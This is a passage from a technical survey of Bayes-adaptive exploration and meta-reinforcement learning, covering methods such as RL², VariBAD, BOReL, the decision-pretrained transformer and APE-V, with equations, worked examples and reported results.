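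*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simple design of this kind. The policy is a recurrent neural network that receives the current state together with its previous action and reward. Its memory persists between episodes and resets only when the generator draws a new world, so the network can spend the first episode looking for a goal and go straight to it in the second. The title refers to using slow reinforcement learning across many worlds to train a network that learns quickly within each one. At deployment, the network learns only through changes in its memory.

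RL² leaves the belief implicit. Its memory may contain a good summary of which worlds are still possible, but the memory is a list of numbers with no stated meaning, and it is trained only on reward.

### An explicit belief in VariBAD

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, train a separate network to represent the belief. They assume that a short list of numbers $m$, called a latent variable, can describe everything that distinguishes one world from another. The system has three parts:

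```
history --> encoder --> mean and variance of m --> policy --> action
                                 |
                                 `--> sample of m --> decoder --> predicted rewards

and next states

(training only)
```

The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ up to step $t$ and outputs an approximate posterior $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ for each number in $m$. The decoder takes a state, an action and a sampled value of $m$, and predicts the reward and next state. Together they learn by maximising the right-hand side of

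$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H} \mid m)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p(m)\big)$$

This quantity, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the whole trajectory $\tau_{:H}$, which takes too much computation to calculate directly. The first term is high when values of $m$ inferred from the history so far lead to accurate predictions. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new belief is from the prior $p(m)$. Zintgraf and colleagues use the previous step's belief as the prior, so a change in belief has to improve predictions enough to outweigh this penalty. The decoder has to predict the future part of the trajectory as well as the past, which trains the encoder to infer what the history implies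 about places the agent has not yet visited.

The policy $\pi_\psi(a_t \mid s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$ receives the current state and the encoder's mean and variance, and is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Zintgraf and colleagues did not backpropagate the policy's reinforcement-learning loss into the encoder in their experiments, so the encoder was trained only for prediction while the policy learned to use the resulting belief. Training requires fresh interaction with the sampled worlds, although an off-policy version can use logged experience.

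Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with exact Bayes-optimal behaviour in a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from its second episode it does as well as an agent that knows the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in its third episode and Thompson sampling in its sixth. The decoder's predictions showed VariBAD's belief about the goal, with the probability of reward dropping to zero in cells that the agent had visited without success.

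The VariBAD paper also reports tests on four families of simulated robot tasks, in which the unknown was the direction to run, the target speed or the robot's physical parameters. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD did better than RL² in one of the two direction tasks. PEARL, a method similar to Thompson sampling, performed well only from the third episode. Each direction task had only two possible worlds, so a single probability was enough to describe the belief.

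### What a Gaussian belief leaves out

A Gaussian has one peak, whereas an exact posterior can have several. For example, an agent in a corridor of one-metre cells might know that the goal is in the cell to its left or the cell to its right, with equal probability. If $m$ is simply the goal's position, the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the exact posterior is centred on the agent's own cell. It gives that cell a probability of 0.38, though the goal can't be there, and gives each of the two possible cells only 0.24. A Gaussian could instead concentrate on one of those two cells. The KL divergence in the ELBO encourages this because it heavily penalises placing probability where the exact posterior has almost none. The agent would then be nearly certain of the goal's position but wrong half the time.

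Giving a policy only the mean and variance of its belief can affect how it searches. If the belief is split between two separate candidate locations, the best plan is to check one and then the other, while a single broad region calls for a sweep. If both beliefs have the same mean and variance, the policy receives the same input and cannot choose a different plan for each.

In VariBAD, however, the decoder could learn to treat every negative value of $m$ as "left" and every positive value as "right", rather than treating $m$ as a position. A Gaussian centred on zero would then represent the two candidates perfectly. This becomes harder as the number of possible beliefs grows, because the same decoder has to work for all of them. In the grid experiment, the encoder described each belief with five means and five variances, and the agent still came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. Designers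 can also divide $m$ into a fixed set of values and apply Bayes' rule to those, which Zintgraf and colleagues describe as more accurate but harder to scale.

They also expect that when a world falls outside the training distribution, the encoder will infer the wrong belief, and the policy may act poorly on beliefs that did not occur in training.

### Comparing trained agents with exact Bayes

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on prediction and bandit tasks and compared them with Bayes-optimal agents for the same tasks. They compared the agents' internal workings as well as their behaviour, because two agents can act alike while computing different things. The trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones. The two also had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately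 simulate the other. This suggests that the trained networks' memory tracked much the same information as the exact posterior.

Mikulik and colleagues also show that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-learning, meaning that further training does not change an agent that is already Bayes-optimal. This doesn't guarantee that training from a random starting point will produce one. The tasks were also simple enough to have exact solutions available. In harder problems, researchers can usually measure only the return, and a high return does not show that the agent's belief is accurate.

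A perfect approximation would also reproduce features of Bayes-optimality that a designer may not want. For example, a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between a single bet on a coin known to be fair and the same bet on a coin of unknown bias whose expected rate of heads is one half. People tend to prefer the coin known to be fair. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls this indifference ambiguity-neutral and describes changes to meta-training that made agents sensitive to ambiguity and risk in classic decision-making experiments.

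### Combining a learned belief with planning

VariBAD does not plan at deployment, and BAMCP needs a prior from which it can sample models. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned Gaussian belief with sequential Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible futures, called particles, each with its own physical state and belief. At every imagined step, each particle takes an action from the current policy, a learned model predicts the reward and next state, and the encoder updates the particle's belief. The planner copies particles with high rewards and good prospects and drops the others. The first actions of the surviving particles become training targets for the policy.

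Unlike BAMCP, VariBASeD updates beliefs inside the search, which is practical because each update takes only one pass through the encoder. The planner partly corrects the learned belief with one step of Bayes' rule, but this step treats the previous belief as exact, so errors already in it remain.

De Vries and colleagues tested the method on two small problems, with 30 runs each. In a grid with a hidden goal, increasing the planner from 8 particles looking one step ahead to 32 particles looking four steps ahead clearly improved performance. In the second problem, finding the maximum of an unknown function in 20 tries, more particles made performance slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the noise from using fewer particles made the training data more varied. On both problems, performance soon levelled off and then declined slightly.

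The evidence that VariBASeD improves on earlier methods is weak. De Vries and colleagues compared it with only one learned baseline, RL², which did not learn either task in their set-up. They acknowledge that poor tuning may have been the reason, and they did not test VariBAD. RL²'s failure also illustrates that an objective whose optimum is Bayes-optimal can still be hard to optimise.

### Weighting candidate answers in language models

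Large language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a mathematics problem, and they sometimes switch from one approach to another. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this switching as Bayes-adaptive exploration in which the unknown is the correct answer. Its method, BARL, samples five chains of reasoning for each training problem and uses their answers, together with the correct one, as the hypotheses.

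The state $s_t$ is the problem and the reasoning so far, and an action $a_t$ is the next 128 tokens, or pieces of text. A step earns a reward equal to the change it causes in the model's probability of giving the correct answer if it stopped there. BARL also calculates the reward $r_i$ that the step would have earned if candidate answer $y_i$ were correct. It then averages the value of the step over the candidates:

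$$\sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s_t, a_t), \qquad w_i \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_t)\, \prod_{t' < t} e^{-\beta\,|r_{t'} - r_i(s_{t'},\,a_{t'})|}$$

The first factor in the weight is the model's current probability for the candidate, and the second penalizes candidates whose predicted rewards differ from the actual ones. Suppose a step raises the probability of a wrong answer, 12, from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.1. If 12 were correct, the reward would have been 0.4, but the actual reward is −0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the second factor multiplies the weight of 12 by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, which reduces the ratio between 12 and the correct answer from 6 to about 3.3.

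The language model receives no rewards at test time, so it cannot compute these weights. Training has to make it more likely to switch approaches based on the text alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that an adaptive policy can earn exponentially more reward than the best fixed one, but the adaptive policy in their proof learns from a reward whether each candidate answer it reaches is right. Their theorem therefore has limited implications for a model that receives no such reward.

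The first test of BARL was a toy task in which a small network had to repeat the prompt's token three times. The prompts contained 0 or 1 in training and 2 at test. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the two training solutions and failed at test. BARL learned to try new sequences and succeeded, and it learned faster when its hypotheses were limited to 000, 111 and 222. In both versions, the hypotheses already included the test solution.

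Zhang and colleagues compared BARL on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common method that they trained with a reward for correct final answers, and with a baseline that also used the progress reward. The table gives average percentage accuracy over four sets of problems, from three training runs per method.

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
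| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The progress baseline is the closest comparison because it lacks only the weighting over candidates, and BARL scores 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher. Standard deviations across runs were between 0.1 and 0.4 points. Each method's scores come from its checkpoint with the best average accuracy, which may inflate the results for all three.

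In tests on the smallest model, BARL solved problems with up to 39 per cent fewer tokens than the progress baseline and up to 50 per cent fewer than GRPO. It did not achieve this by reconsidering more often. The untrained model produced more phrases signalling second thoughts but solved fewer problems.

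## Can exploration be learned from logs of other tasks?

RL² and VariBAD learn to explore by practising in environments that a designer can generate on demand. A robotics company may have only logs from past training, such as those of a hundred robots that each learned a different job. Offline meta-reinforcement learning uses such logs to train an agent that can explore a new task from the same distribution. Copying the logged behaviour is often not enough, because the logged agents may never have explored in the way the new agent needs to.

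Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a goal hidden somewhere on a semi-circle of radius 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step within 0.2 of the goal, and 0 otherwise. They trained 80 ordinary agents, each with its own goal, and kept the logs. Once one of these agents has learned its task, it heads straight for its goal. A new agent doesn't know where its goal is, so it should sweep along the arc in its first episode and go directly to the goal in its second. The arc is about 3.1 units long and the agent can move 0.1 per step in any direction, so a full sweep takes about 30 of the 60 steps in an episode. A Thompson sampler would instead pick one possible goal per episode and head for it, which tests at most about an eighth of the arc.

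### Attaching beliefs to logged states

Dorfman and colleagues call their method BOReL, for Bayesian Offline Reinforcement Learning. It trains the VariBAD encoder on the logs, then runs it over every logged trajectory to compute the belief an agent would have held at each step. BOReL replaces the logged state $s_t$ with the pair $(s_t, b_t)$, where the belief $b_t$ is the encoder's mean and variance. This replacement, called state relabelling, turns ordinary logs into data from a BAMDP.

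An off-policy algorithm can then learn from the relabelled transitions. BOReL uses variants of Q-learning, which repeatedly moves its estimate of an action's value towards a target:

$$Q(s,b,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',b',a')$$

The target uses the best next action instead of the logged one, so the algorithm can combine pieces of different logs into behaviour that no logged agent showed.

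There is a possible problem with the reward $r$. The Bellman equation for a BAMDP uses rewards and transitions averaged over the belief, but each log comes from one particular task. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that this does not matter if the data consist of whole trajectories. Suppose that nature draws a task from the prior and a fixed policy acts in it, choosing each action from the history $h_t$ alone. Then

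$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\, P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and the same holds for rewards. The two-arm example shows why. Take 1,000 logs in which an agent pulls the unknown arm twice, with 500 from good arms and 500 from bad ones. The first pull succeeds in about 450 of them. Among those 450, the second pull succeeds about 265 times, which is a rate of 0.589. This is the arm's expected reward when the agent gives it a probability of 0.78 of being good, so the logged rewards already have the right average. If someone kept only the transitions from good arms, the same belief would appear alongside a success rate of 0.7, and the agent would overvalue the arm.

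The condition on the policy is demanding. If the logs came from experienced agents that pull the unknown arm only when they have learned it is good, its first pull would succeed 70 per cent of the time in the logs, although a new agent should expect 45 per cent. An agent trained on these logs would try the arm even with two pulls left, when it shouldn't. BOReL's logs can have this flaw because BOReL cuts each training run into trajectories of a few episodes, and an agent late in its training has learned its goal from episodes that the trajectory leaves out. A complete training run does satisfy the condition, because the learning algorithm chooses every action from what has happened so far.

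### When one world explains several tasks

The encoder also has to learn what evidence implies about the task, and logs can make this impossible. Dorfman and colleagues describe two tasks in the same space, one with the reward inside a blue circle and the other with the reward inside a yellow circle. Each logged agent visits only the circle that holds the reward in its task.

| | Reward in the blue circle | Reward in the yellow circle |
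|---|---|---|
| Blue task | 1 | 0, but never visited |
| Yellow task | 0, but never visited | 1 |
| A single world with two goals | 1 | 1 |

The single world in the last row fits both sets of logs if one agent preferred blue and the other yellow. More logs of the same kind would not help, because they would never include an unrewarded visit to either circle.

Dorfman and colleagues call this problem MDP ambiguity. Let $\rho_i(s,a,r,s')$ be the distribution of logged transitions from task $i$, and let $\rho_{M,\pi}$ be the distribution that policy $\pi$ would produce in an MDP $M$. The data are ambiguous if, for some pair of different tasks $i$ and $j$, the set of hypotheses contains one MDP $M$ and there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

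$$\rho_i = \rho_{M,\pi} \quad \text{and} \quad \rho_j = \rho_{M,\pi'}$$

Otherwise the data are identifiable. Identifiability depends on which hypotheses the designer allows. If the designer could rule out worlds with two goals, the logs in the example would be identifiable. Dorfman and colleagues prefer not to restrict a neural network this way, so they look for a condition that works for any set of hypotheses.

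Under their Proposition 2, the data are identifiable if, for every pair of tasks, the rewards or next-state probabilities differ at some state and action that both tasks' logs include. An MDP that explained both sets of logs would have to match both tasks at that state and action, which is impossible because the tasks differ there.

Many common benchmarks already meet this condition. In one, a simulated cheetah must run at a hidden target speed, and its reward at every step depends on how far it is from that speed, so two tasks almost always give different rewards for the same movement. Ambiguity is most likely when tasks differ in only a few places and each logged agent visits only the places that matter to its own task. An agent trained online can visit the other places itself.

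### Relabelling rewards and replaying policies

If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the designer knows each training task's reward function, reward relabelling can remedy this without new data. It takes a path logged in one task and computes what it would have earned in another. Under the yellow task's reward function, the blue agent's path enters the blue circle and earns nothing, which rules out the world with two goals. In the semi-circle experiments, BOReL joins two episodes into one training trajectory and replaces one of them with a relabelled episode from another task. The encoder can therefore train on trajectories in which an agent reaches one point on the arc without reward and then finds the goal elsewhere. From these, it learns that finding no reward at one point makes the goal more likely to be at one of the remaining points.

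The calculation works because a different reward function leaves the path unchanged, but different dynamics would alter it. In Escape-Room, for example, a circular room has one opening in its wall, and the opening's position varies between tasks. A logged agent that walked out through its own opening would have hit the wall in most other tasks. The rest of the log would be wrong for those tasks, including the later actions, because the agent would have responded to the collision. Finding out what it would have done requires running it in those tasks.

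Policy replaying does this. For each trajectory in a given task, the designer runs a randomly chosen trained agent, whichever task it was trained on. Proposition 3 shows that this makes the data identifiable if each task's own agent visited at least one distinguishing state and action for every other task. The same mixture of policies now acts in every task, so two tasks produce the same distribution of paths until the agents reach a place where the dynamics differ. If they never reach one, both sets of paths include the place where the rewards differ. Replaying also makes the choice of policy independent of the task, as Proposition 1 requires, although BOReL replays only half of each trajectory. Replaying requires collecting new data, so Dorfman and colleagues present it as advice on how to gather logs.

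### How well BOReL explored

Dorfman and colleagues tested BOReL on seven families of tasks, using logs from 21 to 100 training tasks and running training three times for each result. They mostly measured the average reward in the first two episodes of an unseen task, where good exploration matters most. They mainly compared BOReL with PEARL, the method similar to Thompson sampling, which they let train online. BOReL got clearly more reward in the tasks that required a search, even though it learned only from logs. In a five-by-five grid, it also beat Thompson sampling with an exact posterior, which suggests that its advantage there came from planning to gather information. They show these comparisons in charts without giving exact figures.

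PEARL's result was partly due to when it updates its belief. In a task with an unknown wind, it adapted only after the first episode. Dorfman and colleagues expect a version that updated after every step to match BOReL there, but still do worse in tasks with a hidden goal.

BOReL did poorly without relabelling or replaying in all four tasks where ambiguity was likely: the grid, the two semi-circle tasks and Escape-Room. Relabelling and replaying made little difference in the other three. On the semi-circle, BOReL went wrong without relabelling because its learned belief settled on the first point the agent reached on the arc as the reward's location. In the logs, reaching the arc had nearly always meant reaching the goal. With relabelling, the belief started out spread evenly along the arc and narrowed as the agent searched.

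The results also depended on the variety of the logs. In a harder version of the semi-circle task, a simulated four-legged robot has to find the goal. The table shows its average return, with standard deviations, for logs that began in different places. The last column shows the results with conservative Q-learning added, a form of pessimism that lowers the estimated value of actions the data cover poorly.

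| Where the logged agents started | BOReL | BOReL with conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| In that region, but not on the semi-circle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| At one fixed point | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

Starting every log from one point lowered the return by about 42 per cent, and pessimism raised it by amounts smaller than the variation between runs. Even with a single starting point, the robot learned to search for the goal, although probably few, if any, of the logged robots had travelled along the arc.

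These logs were more convenient than a company's archived logs would be. Ordinary agents could not learn the four-legged task from its rare rewards, so Dorfman and colleagues trained them with a reward for getting closer to the goal, then restored the rare rewards in the logs. They could do this only because they knew where every goal was.

### Transformers trained on logged decisions

More recent methods often do without a separate encoder. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). Each of its training examples contains a set of logged interactions $D$ from one task, a state $s$ and the best action $a^*$ for that state in that task. DPT learns to predict $a^*$ from $D$ and $s$ by minimising $-\log q(a^* \mid s, D)$, where $q$ is the probability it assigns to $a^*$. At deployment, it starts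 with an empty $D$, samples actions from its predictions and adds the results to $D$, while its parameters stay fixed.

DPT never practises exploration, but it explores anyway. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions approach

$$q(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\theta b(\theta \mid D)\, \pi^*_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $b(\theta \mid D)$ is the posterior over tasks and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the optimal policy for task $\theta$. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as forming a posterior implicitly, drawing one task from it and acting optimally for that task. In other words, DPT approximates Thompson sampling. In the two-arm example, half of the labels for an empty $D$ are "unknown arm", so the network would pull it with probability 0.5. After a success this would rise to 0.78. Like the Thompson sampler, it would earn slightly less over three pulls than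 the Bayes-optimal agent.

The equivalence requires an extra input in tasks that last more than one move. If goals to the left and right are equally likely, an agent that samples every action afresh may switch back and forth between them. Lee and colleagues prove their theorem for a version of DPT that also receives the states and actions from earlier in the episode, so it keeps going left once it has started left.

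They tested the simpler version in Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal. Given interactions from a random policy with an average return of 1.1, DPT reached 61.5 on goals it had not seen in training. When it started with no data, it solved new tasks faster than algorithm distillation, an earlier transformer method, and reached a higher final return than RL². The comparison with RL² is difficult to interpret because RL² had trained to adapt within four episodes, while DPT had 40. A systematic sweep could visit all hundred cells in roughly one episode of 100 steps, so posterior sampling leaves room for better exploration.

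Using optimal actions as labels requires solving every training task first. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues instead used only the logs and final policies of standard reinforcement-learning agents, trained for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 tasks. DPT did about as well as with optimal labels. BOReL's situation is similar, but BOReL learns the long-run value of gathering information, while DPT learns what an agent that already knew the task would do. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of imitating an expert algorithm on data that another algorithm collected. A Bayes-optimal expert could in principle supply better labels for exploration, but this would require solving the BAMDP first.

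DPT's theory also has a version of the condition on logged policies. Lee and colleagues call a dataset compliant if its actions depend on the task only through what the data have already revealed. They show that all methods of collecting compliant data with the same coverage lead to the same ideal predictions. Data from experts break the condition, because an expert's choice is a clue to the best action. That clue can help if the new agent will also receive expert data, but it's misleading if the agent collects its own data, since the agent's choices carry no such clue.

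Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to predict the next action in the chronological learning histories of ordinary agents, so it needs no optimal labels. The network learns to continue the improvement in these histories, and at deployment it gets better from one episode to the next. In Dark Room it made less use of random data than DPT did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the method's aim, which is to improve on the behaviour in its context but not necessarily to find the best behaviour. It also tends to inherit the way its source agents explored. On the semi-circle, nothing in its training would lead it to sweep the arc unless the logged agents did so while learning. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) develops a recurrent version of the method.

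### Larger models and tests of their beliefs

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a version of DPT with 928 million parameters on about 710 million logged steps from 209 tasks, including driving, robot manipulation and heating control. Earlier versions predicted continuous actions with a Gaussian, which can't represent two good actions with a bad one between them. *Vintix II* instead uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into samples from a more complicated distribution. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) uses flows to infer the task.

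On 46 unseen tasks, Polubarov and colleagues gave the model up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. In four of the ten domains, it scored between 78 and 102 per cent of the expert's level, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. They report that it outperformed an earlier model, based on algorithm distillation, by 63 per cent on one set of robot manipulation tasks, but by only 4 per cent on simulated robots with altered bodies or physics. These tests measure how well the model uses demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about exploration. When the model started with no data, it improved over successive episodes in most domains, but these tasks came from its training set. In four domains it came close to the expert in its first episode, which suggests that it identified the tasks quickly and had little left to explore.

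The logs for *Vintix II* came from experts whose actions included varying amounts of random noise. Even a noisy expert acts on knowledge of the task, so the data do not meet Lee and colleagues' compliance condition. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that the model samples from a posterior when it gathers its own data.

Offline models can also fail to explore. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behaviour models trained on logs with broad coverage struggle to learn online because their policies collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour. The paper adds a reward for visiting new states and reduces it over the few episodes the agent has in a new task. This reintroduces the exploration bonus and the problem of setting its size, which a Bayes-optimal policy avoids.

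Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained DPT models behave as the theory predicts, using three kinds of bandit and two properties that any posterior sampler must have. One is that its choices should depend only on the relevant totals. If an arm succeeded three times in five pulls, the order of the successes should not affect the next choice. They sorted the logged results by reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with others that had the same average, and compared the action probabilities before and after in 5,000 sampled environments. DPT failed every test. A redesigned network that ignored order by construction still failed when they replaced the rewards.

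The other property is that an agent cannot expect its own future evidence to move its action probabilities in a particular direction, just as it cannot expect a pull to raise its estimate of an arm's reward. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do and used them to simulate their own futures. One variant violated the property in every setting, and the other did in all but two.

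With 5,000 samples, such tests can detect deviations too small to affect performance much. One of the variants performed almost as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with Gaussian rewards, even without an exact posterior. A designer who wants to use the model's action probabilities to measure its uncertainty would need to check them separately.

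## Why should a policy learned from one dataset keep adapting?

The logs of a single warehouse may not show which MDP the warehouse is, even to a robot that will work in that same warehouse and can see its full state. The robot is then like an agent that may face any of several tasks and has to find out which one it has. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that ignores the past, but the robot doesn't know which MDP it faces. Each step it takes in the warehouse provides more evidence, so it can do better if its policy depends on what has happened since deployment.

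Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, turn this into a formal problem. A prior over MDPs and a dataset $D$ give a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the MDP $M$, the Bayesian objective is

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

This is also the expected return in a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, M)$. $M$ is drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode and then stays fixed, and the agent observes only $s$. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP. It is a BAMDP in which the posterior from the dataset serves as the prior at deployment. The real environment is a single, fully observed MDP, and $M$ is hidden only because the agent doesn't know which MDP it is in.

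One of their examples is a driver whose logs cover the main roads well and the side streets hardly at all. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes and a side street takes 20 if it is clear. If the side street is blocked, pushing on takes 60 minutes in total, but a driver who notices the blockage after 3 minutes can turn back and take the main road, for a total of 36.

| Plan | Street clear | Street blocked | Average at even odds |
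|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20-minute route unused: 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Side street, no turning back | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Side street, turning back if blocked | 20 | 36 | 28 |

The last plan is the best on average, and it needs memory. When the driver gets back to the junction, a policy that depends only on her position would send her down the side street again.

### An exit at one end of a corridor

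Ghosh and colleagues use a corridor of cells numbered from $-n$ to $n$ to show how much reward an agent can lose by lacking memory. The agent starts in cell 0, moves one cell per step and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it leaves, with no discounting. The exit is at one end of the corridor, but no logged trajectory reached either end, so the posterior gives each a probability of one half.

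An agent with memory can walk to the right-hand end and, if it finds no exit, walk back to the other end. This takes $n$ steps in one environment and $n + 2n = 3n$ in the other, so its expected return is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(3n) = -2n$$

A memoryless policy cannot follow this plan, because the plan moves right through cell 3 on the way out and left on the way back. If the policy always goes right from cell 0, it never reaches the left-hand end. It therefore has to choose its direction at random, and random movement is slow. A tendency to step right in cell 3 shortens the trip to the right-hand end but makes the trip back harder.

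The proof adds up these two effects to get a lower bound on the expected length of a trip to one end and back. The bound is a sum of terms $x + 1/x$, where each $x$ is the product of the odds of stepping right in a run of neighbouring cells. Each term is smallest when $x = 1$, which holds for every term if the policy steps left or right with equal probability in every cell. The number of terms grows with the square of $n$, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that no memoryless policy can earn more than $-n^2/2$.

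This bound is loose, and it is below $-2n$ only when $n$ is greater than 4. Calculating the expected times exactly gives an upper limit of $-(2n^2 + n)$ for memoryless policies, so memory helps at every length. With $n = 10$, the adaptive policy averages −20, no memoryless policy averages more than −210, and tossing a fair coin in every cell averages −300.

### Beliefs over value functions

A learner can rarely compute a good posterior over environments. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the posterior over value functions instead, without modelling the environment. Their algorithm, APE-V (Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value Functions), trains an ensemble $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$. Each member represents the policy's value function in one environment consistent with the data. The agent's belief is a vector $b$ with one weight per member, and the weights are equal at the start of each episode.

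The policy takes the state and the belief vector as inputs, and training adjusts it to maximise the weighted average

$$\sum_k b_k\, Q_k(s, b, a)$$

APE-V resembles QMDP, but QMDP values the future as if the agent were about to learn the truth. APE-V instead trains each $Q_k$ to predict the return of the adaptive policy itself, using the target $r + \gamma\, Q_k(s', b', a')$ with the updated belief $b'$. An action can therefore have a high value because its result will help the agent choose later. Training pairs each logged transition with a randomly chosen belief, so the policy is trained on many of the beliefs it might hold at deployment.

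Bayes' rule would multiply each weight by the probability that the corresponding environment gave to the observed reward and next state. Value functions don't supply this probability, so APE-V uses their prediction errors:

$$b'_k \;\propto\; b_k \exp\!\Big(-\big[\,Q_k(s,b,a) - \big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\,Q_k(s',b,a')\big)\big]^2\Big)$$

Suppose two members start with equal weights and a transition gives them errors of 1 and 0.2. The factors are $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and $e^{-0.04} = 0.96$, so the first member's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

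The substitute differs from a likelihood in ways that could matter. Unlike an update by Bayes' rule, it depends on the units of reward. If a designer doubled every reward, the errors would double too, and the same transition would cut the first member's weight to 0.02. Random outcomes also cause prediction errors, even for a member whose values are exactly right.

### Where adaptation helped

In the locked-doors task, an agent has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck indicates which one. The environment is fully observed, but an agent trained on a limited set of photographs will misread some new ones. An agent with a memoryless policy will then keep trying the same locked door, because the state has not changed.

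APE-V had the highest success rate in this task. Ghosh and colleagues also applied the belief update only at test time to an ensemble trained without adaptation, which helped a lot but less than full APE-V training. The fully trained agent made better use of the room's layout, trying nearby doors first instead of strictly in order of likelihood. It could often get out even if only one of its five value functions had interpreted the photograph correctly.

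A pessimistic version of the ensemble did worse than a single member. It scored each action by the ensemble's average value minus a penalty for disagreement, and it often stopped before reaching any door. Suppose one member values going right at 1 and going up at 0, the other has these values reversed, and both value standing still at 0.3. With a penalty of one standard deviation, going right and going up each score $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which is less than the 0.3 for standing still, so the agent stands still.

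The second test used images of mazes. The dataset covered every location in the training mazes, so the uncertainty came from having to solve new mazes. APE-V used only two value functions here. The table gives the percentage of new mazes solved, averaged over four training runs.

| Training mazes | No ensemble | Pessimistic ensemble | APE-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 ± 2 | 23 ± 2 | 31 ± 4 |
| 1,000 | 75 ± 3 | 75 ± 4 | 79 ± 4 |

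The advantage is clearer with fewer training mazes. With 1,000, it is about as large as the variation between runs.

APE-V made only small gains on D4RL, a standard set of offline problems that includes simulated running robots. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with SAC-N, which uses the most pessimistic member of an ensemble to estimate values. Across the five datasets in their main table, APE-V averaged 81.1 and SAC-N 80.0, and APE-V did worse on one. The two methods did about equally well on data from random policies and on data that included expert demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement "relatively minor" and suggest that these datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between. On one walking task, though, the adaptive policy did better than a policy that followed any single ensemble member throughout.

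The D4RL comparison doesn't show what happens without pessimism, because APE-V added adaptation to a pessimistic method. It trained each of its value functions with SAC-N, as Ni and colleagues point out in their paper on long-horizon offline learning.

### Planning for the average or for the worst

Let $\mathcal{M}_D$ be the set of environments consistent with the data. Pessimistic methods approximately solve the problem on the left, and Bayesian methods the one on the right:

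$$\max_\pi\, \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_D} J_M(\pi) \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Ni and colleagues show how many pessimistic algorithms implicitly assume a worst case. Some estimate future value using only actions found in the data. This is equivalent to assuming that any other action leads to the lowest possible reward forever. Others subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, which amounts to a softer version of worst-case planning.

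The choice of objective is separate from the choice to use memory. In the corridor, a worst-case planner with memory could toss a coin once to pick a direction, walk to that end and turn back if the exit wasn't there. It would earn −2n on average wherever the exit was. In the driver's problem, the side street takes 36 minutes in the worst case even if she can turn back, so a worst-case planner always takes the main road. A Bayesian planner tries the side street if the probability that it is clear is above 0.375.

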